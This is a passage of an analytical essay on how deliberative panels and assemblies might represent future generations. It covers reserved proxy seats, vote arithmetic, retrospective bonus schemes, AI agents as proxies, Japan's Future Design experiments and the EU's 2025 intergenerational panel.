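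The same guardian should not both draft the question and review the answer, because she would be judging a result she had helped to shape. A convenor with only one guardian could safely use her as witness and reviewer, and let others comment on the question. Most convenors have no guardian. They can appoint a witness or a reviewer themselves, but she will have no right to documents, no fixed term and no statute to cite when someone asks, as people asked Shoham, what authority she has to speak for the unborn.

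## Giving proxies seats or votes inside the body

A convenor who wants future people to have more than a witness can reserve seats for proxies on the body. She then has to decide who will sit in them, who will choose the proxies, how much their votes will count, and how to keep them loyal to people who cannot complain. Existing parliaments offer few models. *Types of institutional proxy representatives for future generations in democracies* lists Finland's Committee for the Future and Germany's Parliamentary Advisory Council on Sustainable Development among the institutions that represent future people, but both consist of sitting legislators, who answer to living voters. Political theorists have proposed going much further.

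### Finding people to fill the seats

In 1996 Andrew Dobson proposed that the environmental movement vote on behalf of future generations. Its members would form a special constituency and elect some of their own members to parliament to represent future people. Unlike an appointed guardian, such a proxy would answer to voters who care about the future and can vote her out.

But someone has to decide who belongs to the constituency. If anyone can join by signing a form, a mining company can enrol its staff. If officials check whether applicants are sincere, the state is testing citizens' beliefs before it lets them vote. Members who also kept their ordinary vote would have two votes. And they would vote for what they themselves want, which may include a quieter coast as well as a habitable planet in 2150. On a panel about AI, the equivalent constituency would be people who already worry about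 AI, and opponents could fairly complain that the organisers had given ten seats to one side.

Ekeli avoids the membership list by letting the whole electorate fill the reserved seats. But those are the same voters whose impatience was the reason for reserving seats, and a candidate who promised to protect posterity without asking anyone to give anything up would probably do well.

A more popular idea is to give the seats to young people, who will live longer with the results. In *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, John looked for evidence that the young would use extra power differently and found little. He cites 14 findings on whether people become less willing to wait for money or other goods as they age. Five show that they do, six show the opposite, and three show no relationship. Many of these studies used delays of less than a year, so they are weak evidence about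 climate policy or nuclear waste.

Studies of political choices are more relevant, and they show that age has a small effect or none. An analysis of 305 Swiss referendums found that a 20-year-old was 10 percent more likely than an 80-year-old to vote for the environment. In another study, researchers asked 1,213 Americans about a pension reform that would raise taxes and cut benefits for a time to prevent much larger rises and cuts later. Age made no discernible difference to their answers. Respondents were put off by doubts about whether the reform would work and whether later politicians would stick to it. If the Swiss result holds for panels, replacing ten members aged 80 with ten aged 20 would produce at most about one extra vote for the environment.

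John does not think extra power for the young is unfair. Everyone is young once, so a permanent rule would give each person the same total influence over a lifetime. That defence does not cover a panel that meets only once, because a 70-year-old member had no extra power when she was young. John also notes that the philosopher Juliana Bidadanure defends youth quotas in parliament on other grounds, including the value of having members of different ages. A convenor can accept her case and seat plenty of young people, as the European Commission did in 2025, without calling them proxies for the unborn.

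In *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, Byskov and Hyams argue that a representative is legitimate if we can reasonably expect that future people would approve of her if they could. They compare her to a relative who decides on treatment for an unconscious patient and has to ask what the patient would have chosen. Since anyone can claim to pass this test, they derive from it two tests that are more practical. A representative should have lived with conditions like those that future people will face, and she should have a strong motive to defend those people.

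Byskov and Hyams conclude that the most suitable proxies on climate policy come from communities that climate change has already harmed. Someone whose home has flooded knows things about floods that a briefing cannot convey. Byskov and Hyams also rely on psychological research suggesting that people who have been through similar experiences feel more empathy, and that empathy leads people to help. Choosing proxies this way also makes cheating harder, because it is easier to check whether someone's home has flooded than whether they care about future generations.

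For a familiar hazard, this seems the best selection rule. The convenor of the nuclear waste panel could follow it by reserving seats for people who have lived beside a leaking dump, as the residents of Love Canal did. But the studies that Byskov and Hyams cite tested empathy with living people, such as victims of the same crime, and nobody knows whether it extends to strangers two centuries away. Affected communities might also prefer quick relief, such as sea walls paid for with debt that later people would have to repay. Byskov and Hyams reply that the same measures often help both groups, since a less unequal society copes better with disasters now and later. That is true, but a panel needs a proxy mainly when the two groups' interests diverge.

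They make their claim only about climate planning, and their argument favours different representatives for different issues. The argument applies partly to AI. Someone wrongly refused a benefit by an automated system knows what it is like to live under rules that no official will explain or change, and could speak with some authority about lock-in, but no living person has experienced extinction.

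Byskov and Hyams add that future people need only accept the proxy, not the resulting policy. On this view, a convenor should choose a proxy committed to future people, rather than a moderate who already balances the generations' interests, and use the voting rules to do the balancing.

### What ten votes can do

Suppose a panel of 100 adopts a proposal if at least 51 members vote for it, and ten of the members are proxies who vote together. A proposal the proxies support needs only 41 of the other 90 votes, so it can pass with as many as 49 ordinary members, a majority of them, voting against it. A proposal the proxies oppose needs 51 of those 90 votes, although 46 would be a majority.

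The proxies therefore decide the result whenever between 41 and 50 ordinary members are in favour. With fewer supporters the proposal fails whatever the proxies do, and with more it passes. If each ordinary member were equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, the total would fall in this range about 70 percent of the time. If each had a 60 percent chance of voting yes, the figure would drop to a little over 20 percent, so the ten seats matter much less when the panel has a clear majority.

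| Proxy seats out of 100 | Ordinary votes needed if the proxies are in favour | Ordinary votes needed if the proxies are against |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 of 95 (48%) | 51 of 95 (54%) |
| 10 | 41 of 90 (46%) | 51 of 90 (57%) |
| 20 | 31 of 80 (39%) | 51 of 80 (64%) |
| 30 | 21 of 70 (30%) | 51 of 70 (73%) |

With 50 seats, the proxies could block everything, and with 51 they would need nobody else.

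All these figures assume that the proxies agree. If seven of the ten vote for a proposal and three against, it needs 44 ordinary votes to pass. If they split six to four, it needs 45, so the proxies only break a tie among the ordinary votes. A convenor who follows Setälä's advice and seats rival spokespeople, such as Asha, Ben and Clara, will get better arguments, but the proxies' votes will have less effect. If she picks ten like-minded proxies, their votes will have more effect, but Karnein's worry that they may pass off their own agenda as the future's will be more serious.

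The voting rule matters as much as the number of seats. If a recommendation needs 80 votes out of 100, ten proxies can block it with the help of 11 other members but need 70 others to pass it, so their power is mainly to block.

Ekeli later proposed a check that does not need reserved seats. If a third of a legislature believed that a bill could seriously harm future generations, they could postpone the final vote until after the next election or demand a referendum. In a chamber of 100, any 34 members could do this, so ten proxies would need 24 allies. Denmark's constitution already allows a third of its parliament to call a referendum on many bills, for any reason.

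A power to delay is easier to defend than a decisive vote because its holders cannot impose anything on the majority. It is also easy to misuse, because a third of the chamber could hold up a carbon tax by claiming that slower growth would leave later generations poorer. Delay does harm when the danger comes from carrying on as before, as with emissions. Living voters still make the final decision, and they may be no more patient than their representatives.

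A panel has no elections, so it cannot delay a decision until after the next one, but a convenor could adapt the idea by letting any 34 members demand one more weekend and new evidence on long-term effects.

### A separate house for the future

In the two-house parliament that John and MacAskill imagine, the upper house would consist of eligible voters chosen by lottery, perhaps with some experts chosen by a separate lottery from several fields. The house would agree on measurable long-term targets with an independent research body and update them regularly. Its only constitutional task would be to set and pursue these targets, and members would have to cite them whenever they justified a decision in public. Members' pensions would depend on outcomes some decades later. Constitutional rights would protect living people from the upper house and future people from the lower house.

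A convenor could copy the two houses within one panel by counting the votes of the 90 ordinary members and the ten proxies separately and requiring a majority of each. A proposal would then need at least 46 ordinary votes and six proxy votes. The proxies could no longer push through a proposal that most ordinary members rejected, but five of them could block one that all 90 ordinary members wanted.

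Her choice between the two counts should depend on whether she thinks the greater danger comes from action or inaction. A separate count suits a panel that may recommend something irreversible, such as sealing the waste permanently or giving an AI system control of a public institution, because the proxies can veto it. A veto doesn't help against a danger that grows while nobody acts, and a separate count gives opponents of a remedy a second vote in which to defeat it. With a joint count, the proxies can help pass a remedy, but they and a minority of the other members will sometimes outvote the rest.

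John and MacAskill call the upper house speculative and say it would need a stronger long-term culture than any modern nation has. For now they prefer milder measures, including futures assemblies that only advise, partly because they think the Israeli and Hungarian guardians had too much power to last.

Targets create a problem because members will work towards whatever the targets measure. If the target is to reduce the amount of nuclear waste in surface stores, the house can meet it by rushing the waste into a shallow hole. One possible target John suggests elsewhere is the level of existential risk reported in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Nobody who bets on extinction can collect the winnings, so the price of that bet would tend towards zero however great the danger.

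### Paying an assembly by later results

Reserved seats and separate houses do not give future people any way to reward or punish their proxies. John, in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, tries to supply one. He proposes a futures assembly of 100 to 600 people chosen by lot, who would serve a single term of three to five years on a salary like a legislator's. They would advise the government rather than vote on laws, and later assemblies would decide whether they deserved a bonus. If the first assembly met in 2030, the scheme would run as follows:

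1. The assembly of 2030 advises the government. Independent archivists keep a record of its decisions and reasons.
2. The assembly of 2060 spends part of its first year studying that record and the results. It then sets the bonus of each member from 2030 according to how well they served future people.
3. The assembly of 2090 judges the assembly of 2060 on two counts, its own advice and its verdict on 2030. To check the verdict, it has to look back at 2030 as well.
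4. The assembly of 2120 does the same for 2090, and so on.

A member in 2030 who wants her bonus has to consider what people in 2060 will approve of. They will want the approval of people in 2090, so she has some reason to consider 2090 too, even though she will probably be dead by then. This chain is the cleverest part of the scheme, because it extends the incentive much further while each assembly needs to look only one step ahead.

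The second count in step 3 is there because judges may be too kind. Giving away public money costs them nothing and may be pleasant, so without a check they might reward everybody. In an appendix to John's paper, the economist Charlotte Siegmann works out when the check is strong enough:

γ < 1 − δ

Here γ is the value a judge gets from giving someone else one pound, and δ is the share of a pound's value she loses by having to wait 30 years for it. δ combines her impatience, the chance that she dies first, and the chance that parliament abolishes the scheme. Under the formula, she must value a pound promised to her in 30 years more than the pleasure of giving one away today.

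Some invented figures show that the risk of abolition matters most. Suppose a member discounts the future by 1 percent a year, has a 90 percent chance of living to collect the bonus, and faces a 2 percent chance each year that parliament abolishes the scheme. A promised pound is worth about 36 pence to her now, so a bonus would have to be about £27,500 to make up for a sacrifice of £10,000. If the yearly chance of abolition is 10 percent, the promised pound is worth less than 3 pence and the bonus must exceed £350,000. A judge who got even 3 pence worth of pleasure from giving away a pound would then have no reason to be strict. Yet an institution with a 10 percent yearly risk of abolition would last ten years on average, twice as long as Israel's commission did.

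John gives the assembly only soft powers so that politicians will have less reason to close it, and suggests that temporary auditors should still pay the bonuses if they do. But the parliament that closed the assembly could also cancel those payments.

The incentive could also fail if everyone knows which assembly will be the last. If it is the assembly of 2120, its members have no later bonus at stake. The members of 2090 lose their own reason to judge well if they expect the last assembly to judge carelessly. The members of 2060 and 2030 can foresee this, so the incentive disappears for them too. John answers that the last judges may be honest anyway, as jurors usually are without being paid for a correct verdict.

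If nobody knows which assembly will be the last, this unravelling does not start, but Siegmann's model then has more than one stable outcome. Every assembly could reward its predecessor regardless of merit and expect the same from its successor. John thinks honesty is more likely, because the rules of the office would lead everyone to expect it and governments would close an obviously corrupt scheme. This is plausible, but it means that an assembly meant to resist living people's impatience would ultimately be judged by living politicians, who may also be tempted to close an honest assembly that asks too much of them.

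### Results that later judges cannot use

A bonus works only if its recipients live long enough to enjoy it, so John suggests choosing members under about 40 and paying the bonus when they are around 60. In most rich countries this would exclude more than half of all adults, so the assembly would no longer resemble the population. He also considers paying members' children, or supporting members' projects after they die, but admits that nobody knows how strongly such promises would motivate people.

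Some damage appears long after any reward would have to be paid. A canister that will start to leak in 2150 will look perfect in 2060 and 2090, so the people who chose it would collect their bonuses. John wants the law to match an assembly's time horizon to the date of its reward, because members who must protect people a century away but will be judged in 30 years have contradictory incentives. That would make the scheme consistent, but it would leave out most of the people for whom a waste panel needs a proxy.

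If humanity goes extinct, there will be no later assembly to judge the members. Suppose that members will get £100,000 if the next assembly approves of them and nothing otherwise. The fast and slow courses in AI described earlier have 80 and 99 percent chances of survival. If people survive the fast course, they will be rich and certain to approve. If they survive the slow one, they will be less rich, and there is only a 70 percent chance that they will approve. The expected bonus is therefore £80,000 for the fast course and £69,300 for the slow one. Members have good reasons of their own not to want to die, but the bonus rewards the wrong choice because they lose the same amount whether humanity goes extinct or the next assembly disapproves.

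John discusses whether later judges should look at results or at what the members knew when they decided. Judging members by what they knew would help here, since the survivors could punish a reckless gamble that happened to succeed, but they would have to punish people for a choice that had made the survivors themselves rich.

Lock-in is worse for the scheme than extinction, because the judges would still exist but would no longer be independent. If an AI system entrenched one set of values, the assembly of 2060 would probably share those values and award a full bonus to the members who had recommended the system.

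John claims only that the scheme might make policymakers consider the next hundred to thousand years, and thinks it very unlikely to make them consider the next million. He points out that near and distant generations share an interest in human survival, knowledge and a healthy environment, so serving one group often serves the other. But he also calls for further work on mechanisms aimed directly at disasters that would end civilisation permanently.

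A panel that meets for four weekends has no successors to judge it. Its convenor could still follow the archivists' example by publishing the members' reasons and forecasts and setting a date for a review. People in 2060 would then at least be able to see which members were right about the costs.

### AI agents as proxies

Several teams have begun to build software that deliberates on people's behalf, which raises the question of whether an AI agent could hold a seat for future generations. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents already deliberate for living people. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views and joins debates while she is away. It writes an opinion for her, may draft a joint statement, and ranks other agents' drafts. A voting rule combines the rankings to pick a winner. Low and colleagues write that the agents "do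 not hold perspectives of their own".

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a similar idea on questions of AI safety. They asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget in three ways: by personally joining a discussion with AI agents, by sending an agent that had interviewed them, or by giving their views to a single AI system that then decided alone. On a ten-point scale, participants rated taking part themselves highest, with an average of 7.6, followed by sending an agent at 6.9 and being consulted at 6.1.

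Both systems begin with an interview, and nobody can interview a person who will be born in 2150. Someone alive now would have to write the agent's instructions, and the model would fill the gaps with patterns from its training data, which is mostly writing by past and present people.

The website's records suggest that the model's own assumptions might fill those gaps. Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where 1 means identical in content. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone scored 0.745, and those that followed an interview on the topic scored 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written without a fresh interview opened with the same phrase. Low and colleagues think the model's assumptions may be replacing the user's views, though they had only 33 opinions from interviews and did not isolate the cause. For an unborn person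 there are no notes at all. Ten agents speaking for the future would therefore probably produce ten versions of one opinion and vote together, which would give their ten votes the most power.

Users of the website can correct an agent that misrepresents them, but only eight of the 91 whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion, despite weekly emails inviting them to check. Unborn people could not correct an agent that misrepresented them.

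The people who set up the agents would also have a lot of influence. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents pulled the result closer to their clients' wishes when instructed to write more or cooperate less. The result also depended on which company's model an agent ran on. On a panel about AI, the company that supplied the proxy for future generations might have a direct interest in the panel's recommendations.

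Anthis and colleagues mention that an agent could represent a viewpoint instead of a person, which more accurately describes what an agent for future people would do. The organisers could give one agent Ben's theory and another the view that everyone born should have enough, and publish both sets of instructions. Members could then ask each agent to argue its case again assuming a different chance of survival, or for people living in 50 years and in 10,000, and see which assumptions changed its conclusion. The agents could do all this without a vote, and giving an agent a vote would in practice give an extra one to whoever wrote its instructions.

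## Asking living participants to take the future's side

A convenor can change what she asks members to do without changing the seats or votes. She might ask some members to argue for an afternoon as if they lived in 2150, or instruct everyone to consider the interests of future generations. Neither method requires her to find and appoint proxies, and the role-players become ordinary members again when the session ends.

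### A game played by five generations

In Future Design, a practice that the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues developed in Japan, some participants play an "imaginary future generation" and negotiate with the others as people from a later time. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues tested the idea with a simple game in *Negotiating with the future* (2016).

Each group of three people stands for a generation. It has ten minutes to choose between 3,600 yen and 2,700 yen and agree how to share the money. If the group takes 3,600 yen, both sums are 900 yen lower for every later group. If it takes 2,700 yen, the next group faces the same choice.

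| Group | If every group takes the larger sum | If every group takes the smaller sum |
|---|---|---|
| First | 36 | 27 |
| Second | 27 | 27 |
| Third | 18 | 27 |
| Fourth | 9 | 27 |
| Fifth | 0 | 27 |
| Total | 90 | 135 |

The first group gains 9 by taking the larger sum, or 300 yen a head, which was about three dollars at the time. Each later group loses 9 as a result, so if four groups are still to come, they lose 36 in total. The later groups can do nothing about it because they cannot reward or punish people who have already left the room.

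The researchers recruited 210 students at Kochi University of Technology in 2014. Of these, 180 made decisions in twelve chains of five three-person groups, and the other 30 formed sixth groups that only received what was left. In five of the chains, the members of each group talked and chose. In the other seven, one member of each group drew a card with instructions to negotiate with an eye to "maximizing the benefits of those that negotiate after your group". Her own pay still came out of whatever her group took. The instructions referred to groups and never to generations, so that participants would not guess the purpose.

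Only 7 of the 25 groups without a role-player (28 percent) took the smaller, sustainable sum, while 21 of the 35 groups with one (60 percent) did. The role-players also influenced the other members of their groups, 54 percent of whom ended up favouring the smaller sum, compared with 28 percent of the people in ordinary groups. Groups with a role-player disagreed more and talked for almost six minutes on average, compared with three and a half minutes for ordinary groups.

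This is a large effect for such a simple device, but there are several reasons to expect a smaller one on a real panel. One member in three was a role-player, equivalent to 33 on a panel of 100. Each group could read its predecessors' choices on a whiteboard, so the 60 decisions were not independent. The participants were students following professors' instructions, and Kamijo and colleagues accept that some may have done what they thought was expected. They asked for replications in places with weaker pressure to conform, such as Australia. Even so, 10 of the 33 role-players whose final view the researchers could classify favoured the larger sum.

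### Yahaba, rice and a council in vests

Some Japanese towns were already using the method. Yahaba, in northern Japan, asked residents to draw up a vision for 2060. Some groups spoke as themselves and others as people living in Yahaba in 2060, and the two sides then negotiated. These residents had a harder task than the students, because they had no card describing what later people would want, but they did know the roads, schools and water pipes that the people of 2060 would inherit. Because the role-players took part throughout, nobody can tell which parts of the plan the town would have adopted without them.

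*Consumers’ values and preferences for long-term policies in multifaceted rice production* (Nakagawa, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to adults and a real policy question, with a comparison group. Japan's rice harvest has shrunk by more than 40 percent since 1970, and the government has to decide whether to let it shrink further. Of the four options offered, Option 1 accepted the decline, and Option 4 tried to reverse it with digital technology and a historic change of policy, mostly at the expense of small farmers. An online research firm recruited 153 consumers aged 20 to 69, who read a briefing, watched a video and stated their preferences. About a week after receiving the briefing, they met online in 41 small teams for half an hour.

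Twenty teams discussed which option would be best as a first step towards 2053. The other 21 teams discussed which option they, as people living in 2053, wanted the people of 2023 to have chosen. They had to begin every statement with "Now, in 2053". Before the discussion, they spent ten minutes writing messages to the Japanese of the 1980s about the controversy then over whether record rental shops would help or ruin the music industry. After the discussion, the researchers told the role-players that the scenario was over and asked everyone for their preferences as people of 2023.

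Nakagawa and colleagues report that the role-play roughly doubled the odds of preferring a more ambitious option (odds ratio 2.12, 95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 4.04). This figure probably exaggerates the effect, because 52 percent of the future role-players already preferred Option 4 before the discussion, compared with 40 percent of the others, so their odds of preferring it were already about 1.6 times as high. Afterwards the shares were 65 and 45 percent. The calculation adjusts for age, sex and how often people share their experience with the young, but not for their initial preferences.

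Similar numbers of people also changed their minds in both groups. Among the role-players, 18 moved to a more ambitious option and 7 to a less ambitious one, compared with 19 and 8 in the ordinary teams, so the net change was 11 people in both. However, more of the role-players had started at Option 4 and could not move any higher. Of those who could, 18 of 37 did, compared with 19 of 45 in the ordinary teams. With so few people, that difference of about six percentage points is too small to distinguish from chance. Half an hour's discussion with a good briefing seems to have moved both groups, and the role-play may have added a little.

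Nakagawa and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not measure how long any change lasted. They cite earlier experiments, some by members of the same team, that found lasting changes in attitude. A brief change would be enough to alter the recommendations of a panel that reports on its last afternoon, but members who later went back to their old views might not defend those recommendations.

The European Commission's in-house design team also ran an Intergenerational Council in 2025 to help prepare the Commission's strategy on fairness between generations (EU Policy Lab, *Making room at the table*, 2025). About 40 people of different ages took part. Some put on a vest and spoke for the unborn, while "translators" spoke for animals, plants and ecosystems. The groups imagined a good future and worked backwards to the steps it would require. They proposed education that keeps pace with technology,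 housing that local communities help to design, and a stronger voice for civil society, among other ideas, but these could all have come from a meeting about present-day Europe.

The Commission's researchers wanted the exercise to end the habit of setting generations against each other. *Intergenerational dialogue in support of the design of the Strategy on Intergenerational* (Bol, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shift from conflict to collaboration. Collaboration suits a meeting between students and pensioners, but it may waste the main advantage of Future Design. In the Kochi experiment, the role-player made a difference by disagreeing. A role-player who joins a consensus about solidarity has not told the other participants what they would have to give up for future generations.

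### Whose interests the role-players express

In both the game and the rice study, the researchers decided in advance what future people want, so neither tested whether role-players can discover it. In the game, later groups wanted more yen. In the rice study, the briefing rated each option for its effect on food security, the environment and rice culture in 2053, and gave the higher-numbered options better ratings. Participants only had to decide how much weight to give these interests.

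The future people in these studies were also unusually close to the participants. The students could see the next groups in the waiting room, which Kamijo and colleagues list as a limitation. Many of the rice consumers will still be alive in 2053, so a 30-year-old who spoke for that year was speaking partly for herself at 60. These were necessary people in the earlier sense, who would exist whatever anyone chose, so a student holding the card was more like an advocate for the farmer across the border than for the woman of 2150.

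Kamijo and colleagues asked whether their role-player had merely made people kinder in general. They reasoned that a general appeal to kindness would work best on people who already cared about others, whom they identified with a questionnaire after the game. But almost half of the groups made up entirely of such people took the smaller sum, with or without a role-player. The role-player made a difference only in groups with at least one less generous member. The researchers concluded that the data did not support greater kindness as the explanation.

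But a reminder to be kind could easily most affect people who would otherwise forget, so the result fits both explanations. A better test would have the card-holder speak for a different absent group, such as students at another university. If groups became equally generous to those students, the effect would have little to do with the future. The rice study is ambiguous in the same way, because its effect was clearest among people who seldom pass on their experience to the young.

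According to Nakagawa and colleagues, Future Design relies on the working hypothesis that living people become happier when they give up present benefits for later generations. If so, its role-play brings out a wish that people already have. That would be useful on a panel, whose members may care about 2150 and still spend four weekends discussing electricity bills. But a convenor should not treat a role-player's speech as evidence about 2150, because playing someone from that year doesn't give a participant any knowledge of it.

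A panel can check how much of a role-player's testimony depends on who is playing the role. Suppose a panel on nuclear waste asks two groups to speak for future generations and has them prepare in separate rooms. Both groups will probably insist on clean water, but one may want the spent fuel sealed for ever while the other wants it kept retrievable as a resource. The panel would then know that the demands about the fuel came from the players, and could treat that question as open.

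The ten-minute exercise about record shops may be more useful than the main role-play, because in it the participants really were the future generation. People alive in 2023 had inherited the decisions of the 1980s and could say truthfully whether they regretted them. The waste panel could begin the same way, by asking members what they wish the engineers and ministers of the 1970s had done with the first spent fuel. Some would wish their predecessors had disposed of it permanently, and others would be relieved that they hadn't sealed away waste they barely understood. Members would learn from one another, as people living with the result, that later people judge a decision partly by the choices it left them.

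### Futures assemblies

Participants play a role for an afternoon, but a government could make representing the future a deliberative body's permanent task. John and MacAskill propose a futures assembly of 50 to 250 members, who would serve for about two years with an explicit mandate to represent the interests of future generations. They would set their own agenda, summon experts and publish their advice. In a later version, John adds bonuses for members based on later results.

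John and MacAskill expect the mandate itself to make members look further ahead than ordinary citizens would. Members chosen by lot have no campaign to finance and no election to win. Citizens' assemblies have a record of reaching agreement on subjects that divide political parties. John and MacAskill also think that because the members would resemble the population, their advice would have nearly as much authority as a consensus statement from the whole public, and a government that ignored it would do some damage to its reputation.

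The first and last of these claims are hard to combine. Suppose that two panels of 100, both perfectly representative of the public, consider the waste site. The first is asked, as usual, to advise the country, and supports the shallow store by 60 votes to 40. The second must represent future generations, and supports the deep one by 70 to 30. If the mandate works as intended, it should make this kind of difference. But the government can then answer that the first panel shows what the public would think after hearing the evidence, while the second shows what the public would think if it were acting for someone else.

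John and MacAskill could reply that most people accept duties to later generations and neglect these duties only because they aren't given time to consider them. On that view, a panel with a mandate to represent future people would express the public's considered judgement, while a panel without one would express its habits. The reply would be convincing if the public had chosen the mandate, for example in a referendum. A mandate written by officials is not evidence that the public shares its priorities.

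Some critics object to trying to make institutions think further ahead at all. John and MacAskill say one cause of short-termism is the habit of repeating policies that worked in the recent past, and suggest that governments at first misjudged the new coronavirus because they assumed it would behave like earlier ones. The critics answer that relying on experience is often wise, because experts' long-range forecasts have been badly wrong. In the 1970s, many experts expected oil production to peak by the 1990s. A futures assembly that believed them might have urged the country to stockpile expensive oil, leaving poor households to pay for it. In the same period, forecasts of overpopulation encouraged coercive birth control in India and China.

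Neither side's examples settle the matter, since failed forecasts and warnings that governments should have heeded are both easy to find. But they do suggest that an assembly's mandate matters. An assembly told to "represent future generations" will be under pressure to make large recommendations about distant dangers. An assembly told instead to look for choices that later people could not reverse would have had less reason to recommend stockpiling oil, because people in the next decade could buy oil when they needed it.

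### What ordinary panels do with the long term

The case for a special mandate depends partly on how well ordinary panels do without one. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, established in 2016, had 100 members and considered abortion, climate change and population ageing. John and MacAskill write that its deliberations substantially shaped the country's Climate Action Plan. That shows the assembly had influence, but it is much weaker evidence that members were thinking about distant generations. Many climate measures also bring cleaner air and more secure energy within a few years, so a member who cared only about the 2020s could have voted for them.

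To find out how far ahead members looked, researchers would have to compare their views on costly long-term measures before and after the sessions, or count how often they spoke about later people. Kamijo and colleagues took the second approach with the Kochi groups, classifying all 3,034 statements by whether they supported the sustainable choice. John and MacAskill cite studies of deliberation that mainly concern polarisation and consensus. They base their claim that a mandate would make members look further ahead on some evidence from research on extra votes for parents and on how institutions shape behaviour.

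The comparison groups in the two Japanese studies offer a rough guide to ordinary discussion. In the game, discussion did little for the future. Most groups without a role-player took the larger sum, usually without any disagreement. Other experiments have found that groups tend to be more selfish than individuals. The rice teams did better, moving a little towards the more ambitious options. They had a briefing that explained what each option would mean in 2053, whereas the students in the game had only their own money to discuss. If that explains the difference, evidence about long-term effects can partly replace a role-player. But the studies also differed in participants, stakes and length, so this is only a guess.

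The European Citizens' Panel on Intergenerational Fairness, a mini-public of 150 members, offers evidence on a larger scale. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), the organisers chose the members by lottery, recruiting door to door in all 27 member states, and asked them how to make the Union "fair for all current and future generations". The European Commission records that the panel met in 2025, in Brussels from 12 to 14 September, online from 17 to 19 October, and in Brussels again from 14 to 16 November. A committee of outside experts advised it. Members drafted proposals in twelve groups, and on 16 November they adopted 24 recommendations and five principles and presented them to Commissioner Micallef.

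Seven of the 24 recommendations are mainly about education. Others concern housing, food, farming, defence, pensions, health services, cross-border tax and European identity. Many of these would help people born in the coming decades, who will use the same schools and houses. Very few would matter more to someone in 2150 than to a voter today, although the panel called for limits on AI and for a European committee on environmental accountability.

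Much of this is probably due to the question, which covered current and future generations together. One of its two parts was about improving communication and solidarity between generations, which only living people can do. When a question covers both the members' own interests and those of people not yet born, members can answer most of it without considering the unborn. A convenor who wants advice about the distant future should ask about it separately, in its own session.

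In one recommendation, the panel asked the Union to take future generations' interests into account systematically and to create an independent Council for Intergenerational Fairness to represent them in policymaking. So the panel's 150 members, who had been asked to think about the future, concluded that their own panel was not enough. Winzer reports that the council would consist of a body of specialists and a body of randomly chosen citizens, who would contribute everyday experience and make its advice more acceptable to the public.

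### What the Commission took from its panel

The European Commission's strategy of March 2026 contains no such council. In its reply to the recommendation, the Commission recommits to the Youth Check, which examines how new policies may affect young people, and promises young people more chances to contribute to debates that shape their future. The citizens had asked for someone to speak for people who do not exist yet, but the Commission offered a better hearing to young people alive today. *The EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026), by the Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations, criticises the omission. The Foundation also wanted the council, so its disappointment is unsurprising, but it is right that the strategy gives future people no representative.

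The European Commission took more from the panel's general ideas. The members had called for a renewed contract between generations, in which each has duties to the others, and the Commission presents its strategy as a new intergenerational "contract" in response. It also says the panel contributed to the strategy's division into fair policymaking, fair opportunities and fair places. Partnerships with libraries, museums and sports clubs respond to the members' wish for old and young to learn more from each other.

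The panel's effect on larger policies is harder to judge. On housing, farming, skills and defence, the Commission mostly lists measures it had already launched or planned, and says they overlap with the citizens' requests. For recommendations beyond the Union's powers, it invites other institutions and the member states to do more. It also plans an event to tell the panel's members what became of their work. Winzer, who watched the final session, considers this kind of feedback rare at the European level. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations notes that such strategies often lead to laws later.

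John and MacAskill expected governments to damage their reputations if they ignored an assembly that resembles the public. The Commission's case suggests that a government can avoid most of this damage by thanking the members, adopting their language, and answering the awkward request with something that sounds similar. A convenor could make this more difficult by asking the authority to explicitly accept or reject each recommendation and give a reason. The members deposited their recommendations with the Memory of Mankind, an archive of ceramic tablets in an Austrian salt mine, where people in a later century may be able to compare the request with the Commission's reply.

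### Posterity impact statements

The Youth Check is one of several assessments that officials must complete before a policy goes ahead. The European Commission lists eight member states with such procedures for young people, future generations or both. Five of these procedures, in Finland, Sweden, France, Germany and the Flemish part of Belgium, have names that refer to children or young people. John and MacAskill want to extend the idea to people in the more distant future through a posterity impact statement, a published assessment of how a proposed law would affect later generations. A statement requires no extra seats, role-play or assembly, and a panel could ask for one as part of its evidence.

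The model is the environmental impact assessment, which many countries require before a large building project. A trigger, such as a likely effect on water or a heritage site, creates the duty to assess. The developer must then forecast the damage and commit to a plan for reducing it. If the forecast is careless or the developer breaks the commitment, a court can make the developer pay for the harm. To create a similar duty to future generations, lawmakers have to decide on a trigger, a time span and a penalty, and each is harder to design than it would be for damage to a river.

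John and MacAskill would require an assessment for any proposed law with significant effects beyond the usual policy window of two to four years. That is a sensible definition of the long term for a government that seldom looks past the next election, but it covers almost every law. A law on school buildings, pensions or road width has effects for half a century. A British bill that Lord John Bird introduced in the House of Lords in 2020 was even broader. It would have required public bodies to publish either an assessment or their reasons for not making one whenever they proposed a change in policy or spending. Officials who have to produce thousands of these documents will soon start copying earlier ones.

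Bird's bill required assessments to look at least 25 years ahead. That span would cover a pension scheme that runs out of money in 2040, but not a waste canister that starts to leak in 2150. A longer compulsory span would not necessarily help, because officials could not honestly predict the effects of most laws that far ahead. The span should vary with the subject, from perhaps 25 years for a tax change to the many thousands of years that spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous.

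Environmental penalties don't work as well for harm to future generations. When a factory poisons a river, the owner is usually still around for the people downstream to sue. If the woman of 2150 wins damages because the state misjudged the waste store in 2030, the taxpayers of 2150, including her, will pay them, and the officials who signed the statement will be long dead. To affect the people who write the statement, a penalty has to come while they are still in office, so someone alive must be able to challenge the statement before the policy goes ahead.

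American law already lets a wide range of people go to court over environmental assessments. Critics argue that a similar right to sue on behalf of future generations would give opponents of any project another way to delay it, including projects that help later people, such as a railway, a power line for wind farms, or the deep waste store. A neighbour who dislikes the lorries could sue on the ground that the statement had neglected people living in the year 3000, and none of those people could testify for either side.

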